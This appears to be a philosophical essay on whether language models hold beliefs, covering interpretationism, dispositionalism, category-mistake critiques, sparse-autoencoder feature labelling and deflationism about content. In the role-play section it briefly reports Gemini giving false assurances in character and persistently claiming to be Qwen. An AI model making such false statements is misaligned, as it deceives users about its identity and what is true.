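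bits. For 1,000 answers and 90% accuracy, that is about 469 bits. The attribution therefore pays for itself if the interpreter can state it in fewer than 531 bits. At 99% accuracy the errors take only about 81 bits, and at 50% they take all 1,000, so there is no pattern of this kind to find.

A pattern can thus be real and still have exceptions. Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that two interpreters might describe the same behaviour differently, make different errors and do equally well overall. He thought no deeper fact would then make one of them right. A representationalist would expect the system's internal states to settle the matter.

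### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett accepted that systems can contain representations. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983) he distinguished three ways a system can have information. It represents something **explicitly** if it contains a formula for it, in some code and in the right place, along with a mechanism that can read the formula. It represents something **implicitly** if its explicit representations logically imply it, as Euclid's axioms imply theorems that nobody has proved yet. **Tacit** representation is know-how built into the way the system works. Dennett's example was a pocket calculator, which can do a vast number of sums. Its circuits turn key presses into the correct digits without storing a list of sums or a set of axioms that imply them.

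He also argued that explicit representation could never be enough. A stored sentence does nothing until something uses it. If the instructions for using it were another stored sentence, something would have to use that one too, and so on. At some point the system must work in the right way without relying on further stored instructions.

Some part of a model's weights might act as a formula for "Paris is the capital of France" in a code that training produced, though no part does so in a code that an engineer wrote. If no part acts as such a formula, the model has the fact tacitly, as the calculator has its sums. An interpretationist would not consider that a lesser form of belief.

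### Belief as a set of dispositions

Robert Stalnaker gave the classic statement of the dispositional version in *Inquiry* (1984), where he defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, a person who desires P is inclined to act in ways that would help make P true if their beliefs were true. A person who believes P is inclined to act in ways that would help get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true.

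Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so a single action reveals very little about either, since many combinations of the two could produce it. An interpreter has to work out both together from a lot of behaviour, while assuming that the person is more or less rational. For a language model, desires are at least as hard to establish as beliefs. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if humans produced similar text, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative answers and believed that their words did so. He examines whether the same assumption holds for a model.

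Eric Schwitzgebel's 2002 account widens the list of dispositions to cover behaviour, thinking and experience. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, go there for a bottle, infer that they have something to offer a guest, and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. A person can have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a driver who has learned that a bridge on his route is closed but keeps setting off towards it. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no further fact about whether the driver really believes the bridge is closed once we have said what he does, thinks and feels, and in which circumstances.

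Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call accounts of belief that include experience "wide" and those that leave it out "narrow". If language models have no experiences, they can be at most borderline believers on Schwitzgebel's wide account, however closely their behavior matches a believer's. On narrow accounts such as Stalnaker's, the lack of experience makes no difference.

### Villagers, tectonic plates and quasi-beliefs

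Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, programs that give a language model a written memory and use it to make plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager has a "memory stream", a file of sentences about its history, goals and observations. The program passes the important sentences to the language model, which writes the villager's plan for the day. One villager began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would be very hard to explain this long series of conversations without mentioning the party. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable narrow dispositionalist or interpretationist theory.

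The system in this example has stored beliefs, although the theory it illustrates doesn't need them. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a villager's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means P. In Dennett's terms, the representation is explicit, and anyone can open the file and read it. But a dispositionalist counts the sentence as a belief only because of what the program does with it. The same sentence would not be the villager's belief if it were in a file that the program never opened.

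An ordinary chatbot may have no such file. In a comment on an essay at the blog pauldfr, Simon Goldstein describes the "objective interpretationism" that he and Harvey Lederman defend for these systems. He compares beliefs to tectonic plates. On his account, there are such plates if and only if the best geological theory includes them, which it does if they help explain the geological data. In the same way, there are beliefs if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. He adds that this does not require structured internal representations, and that beliefs on this view are no more "as if" than plates are. The blog's author replied that plates seem to do more than help organise data, because geologists infer that they exist as units with causal powers. The challenge is fair, because a plate can be located and its movement measured independently of the earthquakes it explains,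 and it is unclear what the equivalent evidence would be for a belief with no internal state behind it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider how interpretationism could explain a language model's ability to make up a new name and go on using it to refer to something. This ability is hard to explain if the model is only a kind of library, which passes on what its authors meant and refers to nothing by itself. Interpretationists can say that the model has attitudes of its own, and so can introduce names as people do. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this wouldn't show that models are conscious or intelligent, since on this view even very simple creatures can have attitudes.

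In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that P if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the test only to define quasi-belief. He argues that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A programmer can then say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

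Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the prefix "quasi-" is too easy to apply. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned its users' sentences back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. Dennett's comparative test partly answers this objection. A short list of ELIZA's rules predicts its replies better than attributing a desire to it does, and nobody has a comparably short list for a modern model. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's belief is quasi or actual, and that the new term only postpones the decision.

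### Belief and acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) give a more practical argument for starting with behaviour. They criticise the common method of listing the features of a belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and then looking for an internal representation that has them. They object mainly that other attitudes have these features too.

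Their example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A person planning building work may assume the cost will be at the top of the builder's estimate, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. The same person would name a lower figure if offered a prize for guessing the actual cost. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change.

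A claim that a model accepts without believing can still guide its output, fit with its other claims and appear across many subjects. A probe trained on true and false sentences might therefore respond in the same way to what a model believes and what it only accepts. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see which one has an effect. Friedman and Duede make a similar point about fragmented belief, in which different situations bring out different beliefs.

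The argument works against probes as researchers usually train them, but not against looking inside models in general. Researchers could vary the stakes and record a probe's readings as they did so. Friedman and Duede allow for something like this, though they call designing a suitable dataset "a research task in itself". Even then, researchers would need to know from behaviour how belief differs from acceptance before they could test whether a probe had detected the difference.

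They call their alternative *ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis* and model it on an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Some fish produce a weak electric field to find their way in the dark, and shift its frequency when another fish's field interferes. Researchers studied this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They did not realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched fish hunting. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

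For a language model, Friedman and Duede take the environment to be the conversation. Researchers can vary it in four ways:

- the model's training and its standing instructions;
- the type and wording of the prompt;
- the tools the model can use, such as a search engine or email;
- how much of the earlier conversation remains available to it, and what that contains.

One of their examples is a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues. The researchers first asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or just read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions and choices, the models' stated views had shifted significantly and their actions had shifted with them.

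Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without saying that models have beliefs. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false, and they warn against assuming that behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. An interpretationist has no reason to be so cautious about the word "belief", because on this view a model's belief changes when what it says and what it does change together. But on Friedman and Duede's own distinction, the models might only have accepted the new position for the rest of the conversation. Testing them where a wrong answer has more serious consequences would help to show whether they had.

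### The lookup table again

The standard objection to all these theories is Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a giant table and contains nothing that looks like thought. If the machine gave every reply that a believer would give, then on these theories it would seem to have the same beliefs. Dennett's criterion doesn't obviously exclude the machine, because a description in terms of beliefs would be far shorter than the table.

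One reply is that nobody could build such a table. This doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what belief is, because a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition. But it does show that a language model isn't such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, and only around $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Even a model with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers, so if it answers sensibly across a huge range of new prompts, it must be exploiting regularities.

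Some interpretationists therefore supplement the definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is sufficient for being one, and *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds background conditions. One such condition could exclude systems that only retrieve prepared replies. This would rule out the lookup table, but it would also make belief depend partly on how a system works internally.

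How much mechanism matters depends on the concept. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, separates "deep" mental concepts, which require a particular mechanism, from "shallow" ones, which mostly don't. Some people report having no mental images but can still tell accurately whether two objects are the same shape rotated. Psychologists say these people do the task without imagery, so imagery is a fairly deep concept. Shevlin thinks belief is shallow, but allows that facts about mechanism can sometimes act as "spoilers" for an attribution. A supplemented interpretationist could treat the lookup table as a spoiler and still place no requirement on how a system stores information about Paris.

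### Playing a part

An actor playing Macbeth behaves for two hours like someone who believes he is a Scottish nobleman. If behaviour determines belief, the actor may seem to believe this too. This objection matters more for language models than for people, because models play roles all the time.

Interpretationists reply that the actor's behaviour fits a wider pattern, which predicts more. Keeling and Street illustrate this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict much of the game by attributing beliefs and desires to the queen. He can predict just as much by attributing them to Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has views about how the queen would act. This second description needs only two minds instead of four. It also accounts for what happens when Roberta does something wildly out of character and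 Callum stops the game to explain the rules. Interpretationists therefore attribute beliefs to Roberta and not to the queen, because that description is simpler and more robust.

The same reasoning can be used to distinguish cases in models. Gemini gave false assurances while playing a Secret Service agent but dropped the role when invited to, whereas it kept claiming to be Qwen through ordinary questioning. An interpreter who looked only at the false statements would have missed this difference.

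Some people go further and say that *everything* a chatbot says is role-play. Shevlin objects that role-play normally has an actor behind it, whose real beliefs and intentions explain why the character is predictable. Someone who denies that there is any such actor in a language model needs another explanation of why belief talk predicts the character's behaviour so well. Training on human text is part of one, but Shevlin doubts that it is enough for current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web, analyse images and respond to people. Keeling and Street also find no actor with a mind of its own behind the character, and they conclude that the character is plausibly a believer. (Who or what holds a model's beliefs is a separate question.)

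Keeling and Street compare such a character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who separately tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from his beliefs would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could correct them. A chatbot's replies can prove both people wrong in the same way. Keeling and Street accept that this doesn't justify attributing beliefs in every conversation. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model replies like a pirate, the instruction and the model's training explain the reply well enough.

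### Inconsistent answers

The objection that depends most on evidence is that models contradict themselves. If a model gives opposite answers to different phrasings of the same question, there may be no pattern for an interpreter to find. Goldstein and Levinstein note that interpretationists need a model's outputs to be stable enough to explain as the pursuit of goals.

Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model may have quasi-beliefs on many subjects but lack them where its answers vary too much. This fits the calculation above, in which an attribution with a 10% error rate still captured a real pattern. Researchers can then measure how far the objection applies. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred belief predicts the outputs of more capable models better than those of less capable ones.

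Contradictory beliefs can also follow a pattern. Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by supposing that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. An interpreter could say the same of a model that gives one answer in French and another in English, or one to students and another to doctors, and could then predict its next answer from the language or the audience.

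This reply would be empty if an interpreter could add a new fragment for every answer that didn't fit, but Dennett's criterion limits how many can be added, because each one makes the description longer. A description that needs a separate fragment for every prompt is no shorter than the list of answers.

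## The view that this language turns measurements into things

Representationalists look for a model's beliefs in its activations, and interpretationists look for them in the pattern of its answers. Both assume that "belief" stands for something worth finding. Some philosophers think this assumption is a mistake, because it treats a word for what people do as the name of a part. Critics of statistics, whose complaint is different, point out that a method for summarising data will produce a summary of any data, and that researchers tend to mistake the summary for a cause.

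### Looking for the University

In *Descartes' myth*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The visitor has already seen it, because the University is just the way these things are organised. Ryle called the visitor's error a category mistake, which means treating a word of one logical type as if it belonged to another. The earlier example of team spirit comes from his foreigner at a cricket match, who can see who bowls and who bats but not whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

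Ryle argued against the theory, which he traced mainly to Descartes, that a mind is a non-physical thing attached to a body. He thought people reached it by noticing that words like "thinking" don't describe mechanical processes, and assuming that they must therefore describe processes of some other kind, with causes and effects of their own. That assumption led them to suppose a hidden place where those processes went on. Ryle rejected the assumption. He accepted that mental processes occur, such as doing long division or making a joke, but he denied that they are further items on the same list as the physical ones, just as a pair of gloves isn't a further item alongside the left glove and the right glove.

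Someone who inspected every weight and activation in a language model and then asked where its beliefs were would be repeating the visitor's question. But a representationalist can avoid that question by saying that a belief consists of some of the activations. Another of Ryle's examples allows for this view. A child watches battalions march past and asks when the division will appear. The child is confused, but the division is on that road and may go on to win a battle. So Ryle's argument counts against treating a belief as one more cause alongside the activations, but it leaves open whether researchers can identify the activations that make up the belief.

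### What happens when someone understands

An argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) bears more directly on probes. One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" The watcher may have thought of the formula $a_n = n^2 + n - 1$, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just found the series familiar. None of these is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein then supposes that we found something that happened in every case, and asks why *that* should be the understanding.

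The question is hard to answer because an investigator looking for the inner process must first sort the cases by outward signs. People learn to say that someone understands from what the person goes on to do, and in what circumstances. The inner process is of interest only because it matches the sorting based on these signs. As Wittgenstein wrote, "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria." If someone later had the process but couldn't continue the series, we would say that he didn't understand.

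The same applies to a probe for belief. If it marked a claim as believed, but the model denied the claim and never acted on it in any setting, that would be a reason to distrust the probe. Lying is not a counterexample, because a liar usually acts on the truth somewhere, and that behavior is also an outward criterion.

Wittgenstein did not deny that people understand and remember. He wrote that anyone who explains knowledge as a state of some apparatus, such as the brain, should have two criteria for that state, one based on what the apparatus does and another on how it is built. In 1953 nobody could supply the second criterion for a brain. For Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues could specify a direction in the activations for each square, then test it by changing the activations along that direction and checking which moves the model predicted.

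### The brain and the whole animal

Neuroscientists often write that the brain decides, knows or believes something. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued against this in a book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, and defended their case in a later exchange. They call the error the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. As Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

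1. It makes sense to say that something has a belief only if it makes sense to describe it as behaving in ways that show the belief.
2. A child who saw the cat run under the sofa can toddle over and look for it. A brain can't toddle, look, or seem puzzled when the cat isn't there.
3. So it makes sense to say that the child believes the cat is under the sofa, but no sense to say that her brain does.

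Saying that it makes "no sense" for a brain to have a belief is stronger than saying that it is false, because it means no experiment could show that the brain has the belief. The argument doesn't depend on brains being mere mechanism, because the same distinction applies to machines, as when we say that an aeroplane flies but not that its engines do.

Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things similar enough to believing to justify extending the word to them. He said they "sort of" believe, as a small child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child at least does some of what a believer does, such as pointing to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is. They also asked how such half-beliefs could explain anything, for example whether a part of the brain that sort of believes something has a reason to act or only a sort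 of reason.

Bennett and Hacker also object to some talk of representation. Points in the visual field correspond in an orderly way to patterns of firing in the visual cortex, and neuroscientists call this correspondence a map. Bennett and Hacker reply that "to discover a mapping is not to discover a map", since a map needs conventions for reading it and someone who can read it. A scientist can work out past weather from tree rings, but nobody has recorded the weather in the tree. Similarly, decoding a fact from a model's activations with a probe does not by itself show that the model represents the fact. However, their requirement of a reader seems too strict. Othello-GPT's later layers use its encoding of the board to predict moves, and it would be odd to deny that the encoding represents the board just because those layers don't read it as a person reads a map.

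### How a summary became a cause

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known complaint about statistics in *The Mismeasure of Man*, an attack on the idea of general intelligence. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) retell his argument and apply it to AI in *Reify This*, an essay in *The Ideas Letter*. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists such as Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt analysed mental test scores with factor analysis, a family of methods that replaces many correlated measurements with a few "factors". They called the main factor *g*, treated it as a single thing inside each person, and used it to explain the scores from which they had calculated it. Those who thought it was inherited then used it to present social inequalities as natural.

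Two tests are enough to show why there will always be a factor to find. Suppose pupils take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, with scores $x_1$ and $x_2$, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. The simplest method, principal component analysis, looks for the one combination of the scores that accounts for the most variance. If $r$ is positive, that combination is their sum, and if $r$ is negative it is their difference. Either way its share of the total variance is

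$$\frac{1+|r|}{2}$$

which is never less than half. The tests could be replaced by the heights of oak trees and the speeds of boats, and the method would still return a factor. Weatherby and colleagues add the psychologist Paul Meehl's observation that in human affairs everything is correlated with everything, so even a correlation that passes a significance test may mean very little.

Now let $r = 0.28$, so that the main factor accounts for 64% of the variance. Call it $g$, and call the remaining factor $s$. Then

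$$x_1 = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,s \qquad\quad x_2 = 0.8\,g - 0.6\,s$$

This looks like a general ability, $g$, plus a leaning towards words or numbers, $s$. But we can define two other factors, $v = (g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $n = (g-s)/\sqrt{2}$, and rewrite the same scores as

$$x_1 = 0.99\,v + 0.14\,n \qquad\quad x_2 = 0.14\,v + 0.99\,n$$

Now there is a verbal ability and a numerical ability, and no general one. Apart from rounding, both descriptions give every pupil exactly the same scores. In general, if $X$ is the table of scores, $F$ holds each pupil's factors and $L$ says how much each factor contributes to each test, then for any invertible matrix $R$

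$$X = LF = (LR)(R^{-1}F)$$

because $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel. A rotation is the usual choice of $R$. The scores alone therefore can't favour one set of factors over another. Gould made much of the fact that the psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated the factors in the 1930s and obtained several separate abilities in place of a dominant *g*.

The correlation is still real. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so knowing the first score helps predict the second. Gould objected to treating the factor as a thing in the pupil that produces both scores.

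### Golden Gate Claude

Weatherby and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder as a modern, computationally intensive form of factor analysis. Researchers record a model's activations and train the autoencoder to reconstruct them from a large dictionary of features. Someone then has to say what each feature means, as Spearman had to say what *g* was. Since there may be millions of features, researchers usually give this job to a language model, which reads passages that activate a feature and labels it. Weatherby and colleagues call this "automated reification" because a machine now does the interpretation that psychometricians would have done themselves.

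Their main example is an experiment by Anthropic on one of its Claude models. One feature became active for the phrase "Golden Gate", for its translations into Chinese and Tagalog, and for pictures of the bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a fixed value and asked the model what it was, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Weatherby and colleagues consider this case cherry-picked. They found the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" under the label "numeric values and related words" in later experiments by other researchers.

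These are fair reasons to distrust labels, but the essay leaves out a check in the labelling process. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) explains that a language model also uses each label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A label about numbers should score badly if the feature responds to Homer.

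Nor does the argument from rotation carry over unchanged. A basic sparse autoencoder tries to minimise

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise activity. The first term measures the error in the reconstruction, and rotating the factors makes no difference to it. The second term does change. A vector that uses one factor at strength 1 has a penalty of 1 (times $\lambda$), but after a rotation by 45 degrees it uses two factors at strength 0.71 each, and the penalty rises to 1.41. So the method does prefer some factors to others. But it does so because of a penalty that the researchers chose, and a model needn't process information in the units that the penalty favours. (Whether repeated runs find the same features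 is a matter for experiment.)

Weatherby and colleagues also draw on Marx and the philosopher György Lukács to make a much broader claim, that chatbots encourage reification in everyone who uses them. They cite a Toronto man who came to believe, over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had invented a new field of mathematics. This broader claim is about the technology's effect on society, and it could be true even if every feature had an accurate label.

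### Shanahan on "knows" and "believes"

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) discusses ordinary words such as "thinks" rather than features. Shanahan saw no harm in saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously enough to reason with the phone. Language models are convincing enough to mislead people, so he advised researchers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

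In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a program called BOT which country is south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi. The language model inside BOT estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he calls confusing the two a category mistake. He compares this to a nursery rhyme. A model might know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it can't know that "twinkle twinkle little" is true, because the phrase doesn't state a fact.

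He limited the charge of a category mistake to the "bare-bones" model. He thought it made sense to ask whether the whole program had beliefs. For a simple program like BOT, he answered no, because it could not check its statements against the world and revise them.

Some readers took him to mean that a language model is *just* a next-word predictor and so can never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and regrets some of his wording. He says he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", which originally applies to situations like one in which somebody checks whether a pot is full of water, then speaks and acts accordingly. A bare model is furthest from that situation, a simple chatbot is a little closer, and systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot are closer still. He thinks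 the word needs fewer caveats at each step. Many current assistants do several of these things, so by his own account they call for less caution than BOT did. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the method as tracing philosophical puzzles to words used too differently from their everyday use.

In the 2022 paper, Shanahan wrote that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether its word sequences are true. This seems too strong. Othello-GPT also only predicts sequences, yet it has an internal state that can be right or wrong about the board and that changes its predictions. Shanahan could reply that a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no amount of text guarantees that Burundi is south of Rwanda. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it rests on how well the model is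 connected to the world, not on the fact that it predicts words. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues more generally that people are often too quick to say that describing the mechanism makes belief talk redundant, citing the neuroscientist David Marr's point that one can describe the same system at several levels.

### What intervention can settle

Researchers can change any activation in a language model and see whether the output changes, whereas Spearman could not raise a pupil's *g* to see whether both test scores rose. In one of Anthropic's experiments, which Ronge and colleagues describe, researchers asked Claude for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, and its answer was to walk. When they set a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum value, the answer changed to walking across the bridge. If the feature only summarized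 correlations and did not influence the output, there would be no reason for the answer to change in a way that fits the label.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes. They conclude that the method isn't yet reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

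Intervention shows that features are not merely artefacts of measurement, but it leaves two gaps. First, a researcher who sets a feature to five times its maximum learns what the model does in a state it would never normally enter, and the feature may do little in ordinary use. Second, intervention doesn't remove the problem of rotation. Suppose we could intervene on the pupils. Raising $g$ would raise both scores, and raising $v$ would raise mainly the vocabulary score. Both interventions would work, so their success wouldn't show whether pupils have a general ability or two separate ones. To decide that, we would need evidence about how pupils normally produce their answers, for example that a month of reading changes $v$ but not $n$. Similarly, a successful edit to a language model shows that a direction has effects, but we need further evidence to show that the direction is one of the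 model's own working parts.

### Useful summaries

A quantity can also be useful for prediction without being a thing. Ryle mentions the Average Taxpayer, who is not a real person. A finance ministry can still use the average taxpayer's income to forecast revenue, and it makes a category mistake only if it treats the average taxpayer as a real person. An interpretationist can treat a model's belief in much the same way, as a summary of many answers that can be used to predict further ones.

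Gould's criticism applies when someone infers a belief from a set of answers and then uses that belief to explain the same answers. This explanation is circular, and it would seem to work for any model whose answers were correlated. An interpretationist can avoid the circle by predicting answers that were not used to infer the belief, preferably answers to a different kind of question. For example, if a model's answers about geography suggest that it believes Paris is the capital of France, the interpretationist might predict that it will look for addresses in Paris when asked to find an embassy in France. A correct prediction would support the attribution, but it would not show that a single internal state produces all the answers.

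### Parts, wholes and models

Bennett and Hacker's argument doesn't apply to the sentence "Claude believes that Paris is the capital of France", because the sentence is about the whole system. They concede that ascribing psychological attributes to a computer doesn't involve the mereological fallacy, though they still consider it a mistake.

They think it is a mistake because computers grasp no concepts and follow no rules, and produce results much as a slide rule does. But their own criterion is whether it makes sense to describe something as behaving in ways that show a belief, and a modern assistant is easier to describe this way than a slide rule. An assistant that is told a file is in a certain folder can look there, report that the file is missing and search elsewhere. This is not far from the case of the child and the cat.

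The argument does apply to sentences about components, such as "this layer knows that the claim is false" or "this attention head thinks the subject is plural", though even here its strong form is doubtful. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter on the dispute, argues that the criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who are aware of it don't endorse it. *Concepts not just yardsticks but also heuristics* (2011) gives a more modest reason to avoid psychological words for the components of a mechanism, which is that the components need their own vocabulary. That seems right for language models. "This head copies the number of the subject to the position of the verb" describes what the head does, and a researcher can test it without deciding what thinking is.

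Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of attributing to the whole model what they have shown only about a part. Suppose a probe at one layer classifies a statement as false, and researchers report that the model believes the statement is false. If the model then asserts the statement and acts on it in every test, the probe result is evidence about that layer but not about what the model believes.

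## The view that talk of content is a useful gloss

Someone could accept most of these criticisms and still say that a language model represents a name or believes a claim. Deflationists about content defend this way of talking by separating an internal state from what it is about. On their view the state is real and has effects, while its content is a description that researchers add for their own purposes. Fictionalists treat talk of inner beliefs as a pretence that helps people describe and predict behaviour. ("Deflationism" can also mean the view that language models have no minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) opposes that view, arguing that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs to models but that attributing consciousness calls for more caution.)

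### Egan's account

The philosopher Frances Egan developed her deflationary account for theories of the brain. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she argues that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for practical reasons.

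Her simplest example, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is a machine that adds. Two of its physical states together cause a third. One mapping, the realization function, groups the physical states into the types that matter to how the machine works, such as "this switch is up", and ignores details like its temperature. Call the two input states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the state they cause $s_3$. Another mapping, the interpretation function $f_I$, assigns a number to each state. The machine computes addition if, for all its inputs,

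$$f_I(s_3) = f_I(s_1) + f_I(s_2)$$

So the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the state that stands for 5. The switches respond to each other's positions and would do so even if no one had assigned them numbers.

Egan's "theory proper" has three parts: the mathematical function the system computes, the structures and steps that compute it, and facts about what the internal states normally correlate with in the system's surroundings. She argues that together these explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails. Statements about what the states represent in the world belong to a gloss on the theory. The gloss connects the mathematics to the task as people ordinarily describe it, such as seeing where an object is, and helps researchers keep track of what is happening in the system. It can also be a placeholder. For example, David Marr could call a structure in his theory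 of vision an EDGE before anyone had specified how it worked.

### One computation and its gloss

Egan allows that patterns of activation in a network can be vehicles of content, so her distinctions apply to language models. Given a text such as "After John and Mary reached the shops, John handed some milk to", OpenAI's GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". According to Matthew Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in 2022 to 26 attention heads in seven groups, and removing the relevant heads eliminates it.

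The function takes a text containing two names, one of them repeated, and returns the name that occurs only once. It applies to token numbers, and its definition includes nothing about people, shops or milk.

The **mechanism** computes this function in steps. Some heads respond to a name that has already appeared. Others use that signal to suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the position where the model makes its prediction. To explain why the function gives the right answer, the theory proper also needs the fact that in English sentences like this one, the name that occurs once is usually the recipient.

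The gloss is that the model works out who received the milk. Kelly's description of some heads as identifying the subject of the sentence is also a gloss, because those heads only need to detect a repeated name. If English speakers had always used "John" and "Mary" as names for dogs, the content would be different, but the same heads could do the same thing.

### Whether a model can be wrong

If content is only a gloss, it may seem that a model can't misrepresent anything. Consider the text "When John and Mary came in, John's mother gave a bottle of milk to", and suppose we later learn that the milk was for John. The procedure above would favour "Mary", since "John" occurs twice. The final state is then wrong if it represents the recipient, but right if it represents the name that has occurred once.

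Egan accepts that whether an internal state is accurate depends on the gloss. In the disputed case of the frog, a scientist studying the animal's place in its habitat has reason to say that its internal state represents a fly, while one studying how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". The choice depends on the scientist's purposes, but once it is made, the facts determine whether the state misrepresents. If the scientist has chosen "fly", the state misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly.

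The philosopher Marco Facchin objects that this account can't fully explain some errors, such as those caused by adversarial examples. These are inputs, like a photograph with a few slightly altered pixels, that make a network give a wildly wrong answer. The network still computes the same function, so the mathematics alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A deflationist can reply that the theory proper includes more than the mathematics. The altered photograph breaks the usual correlation between the network's internal state and the object in the picture, which explains the failure. The failure is a *mistake* relative to the task people wanted the network to do.

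That reply works for an image classifier, whose users know what they want from it, but it is less satisfying for lying, because whether a model lied depends on what it believes. If the content of its beliefs depends partly on an evaluator's purposes, two evaluators could agree on every fact about the computation and still disagree about whether the model lied. Deflationists can accept this, but they then have to state which gloss an evaluation uses and why.

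### Why some glosses work better than others

A researcher's purposes can select only among the interpretations that already fit the system. Egan points out that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as stock prices unless the states tracked the market, which would require a causal connection to it. The gloss "these heads represent the recipient" predicts the model's next word well because the heads respond to something that usually goes with being the recipient. The theory proper explains why the gloss predicts well and where it will fail, as with John's mother.

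Successful interventions are a stronger challenge to the account. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain heads represent the repeated name, alters their activations to indicate "Mary" instead of "John", and gets the model to answer "John". On Egan's view, the experiment confirms that the heads are real and have the predicted effects, but not that they really have that content. Content is abstract and causes nothing, so the intervention changes the vehicle.

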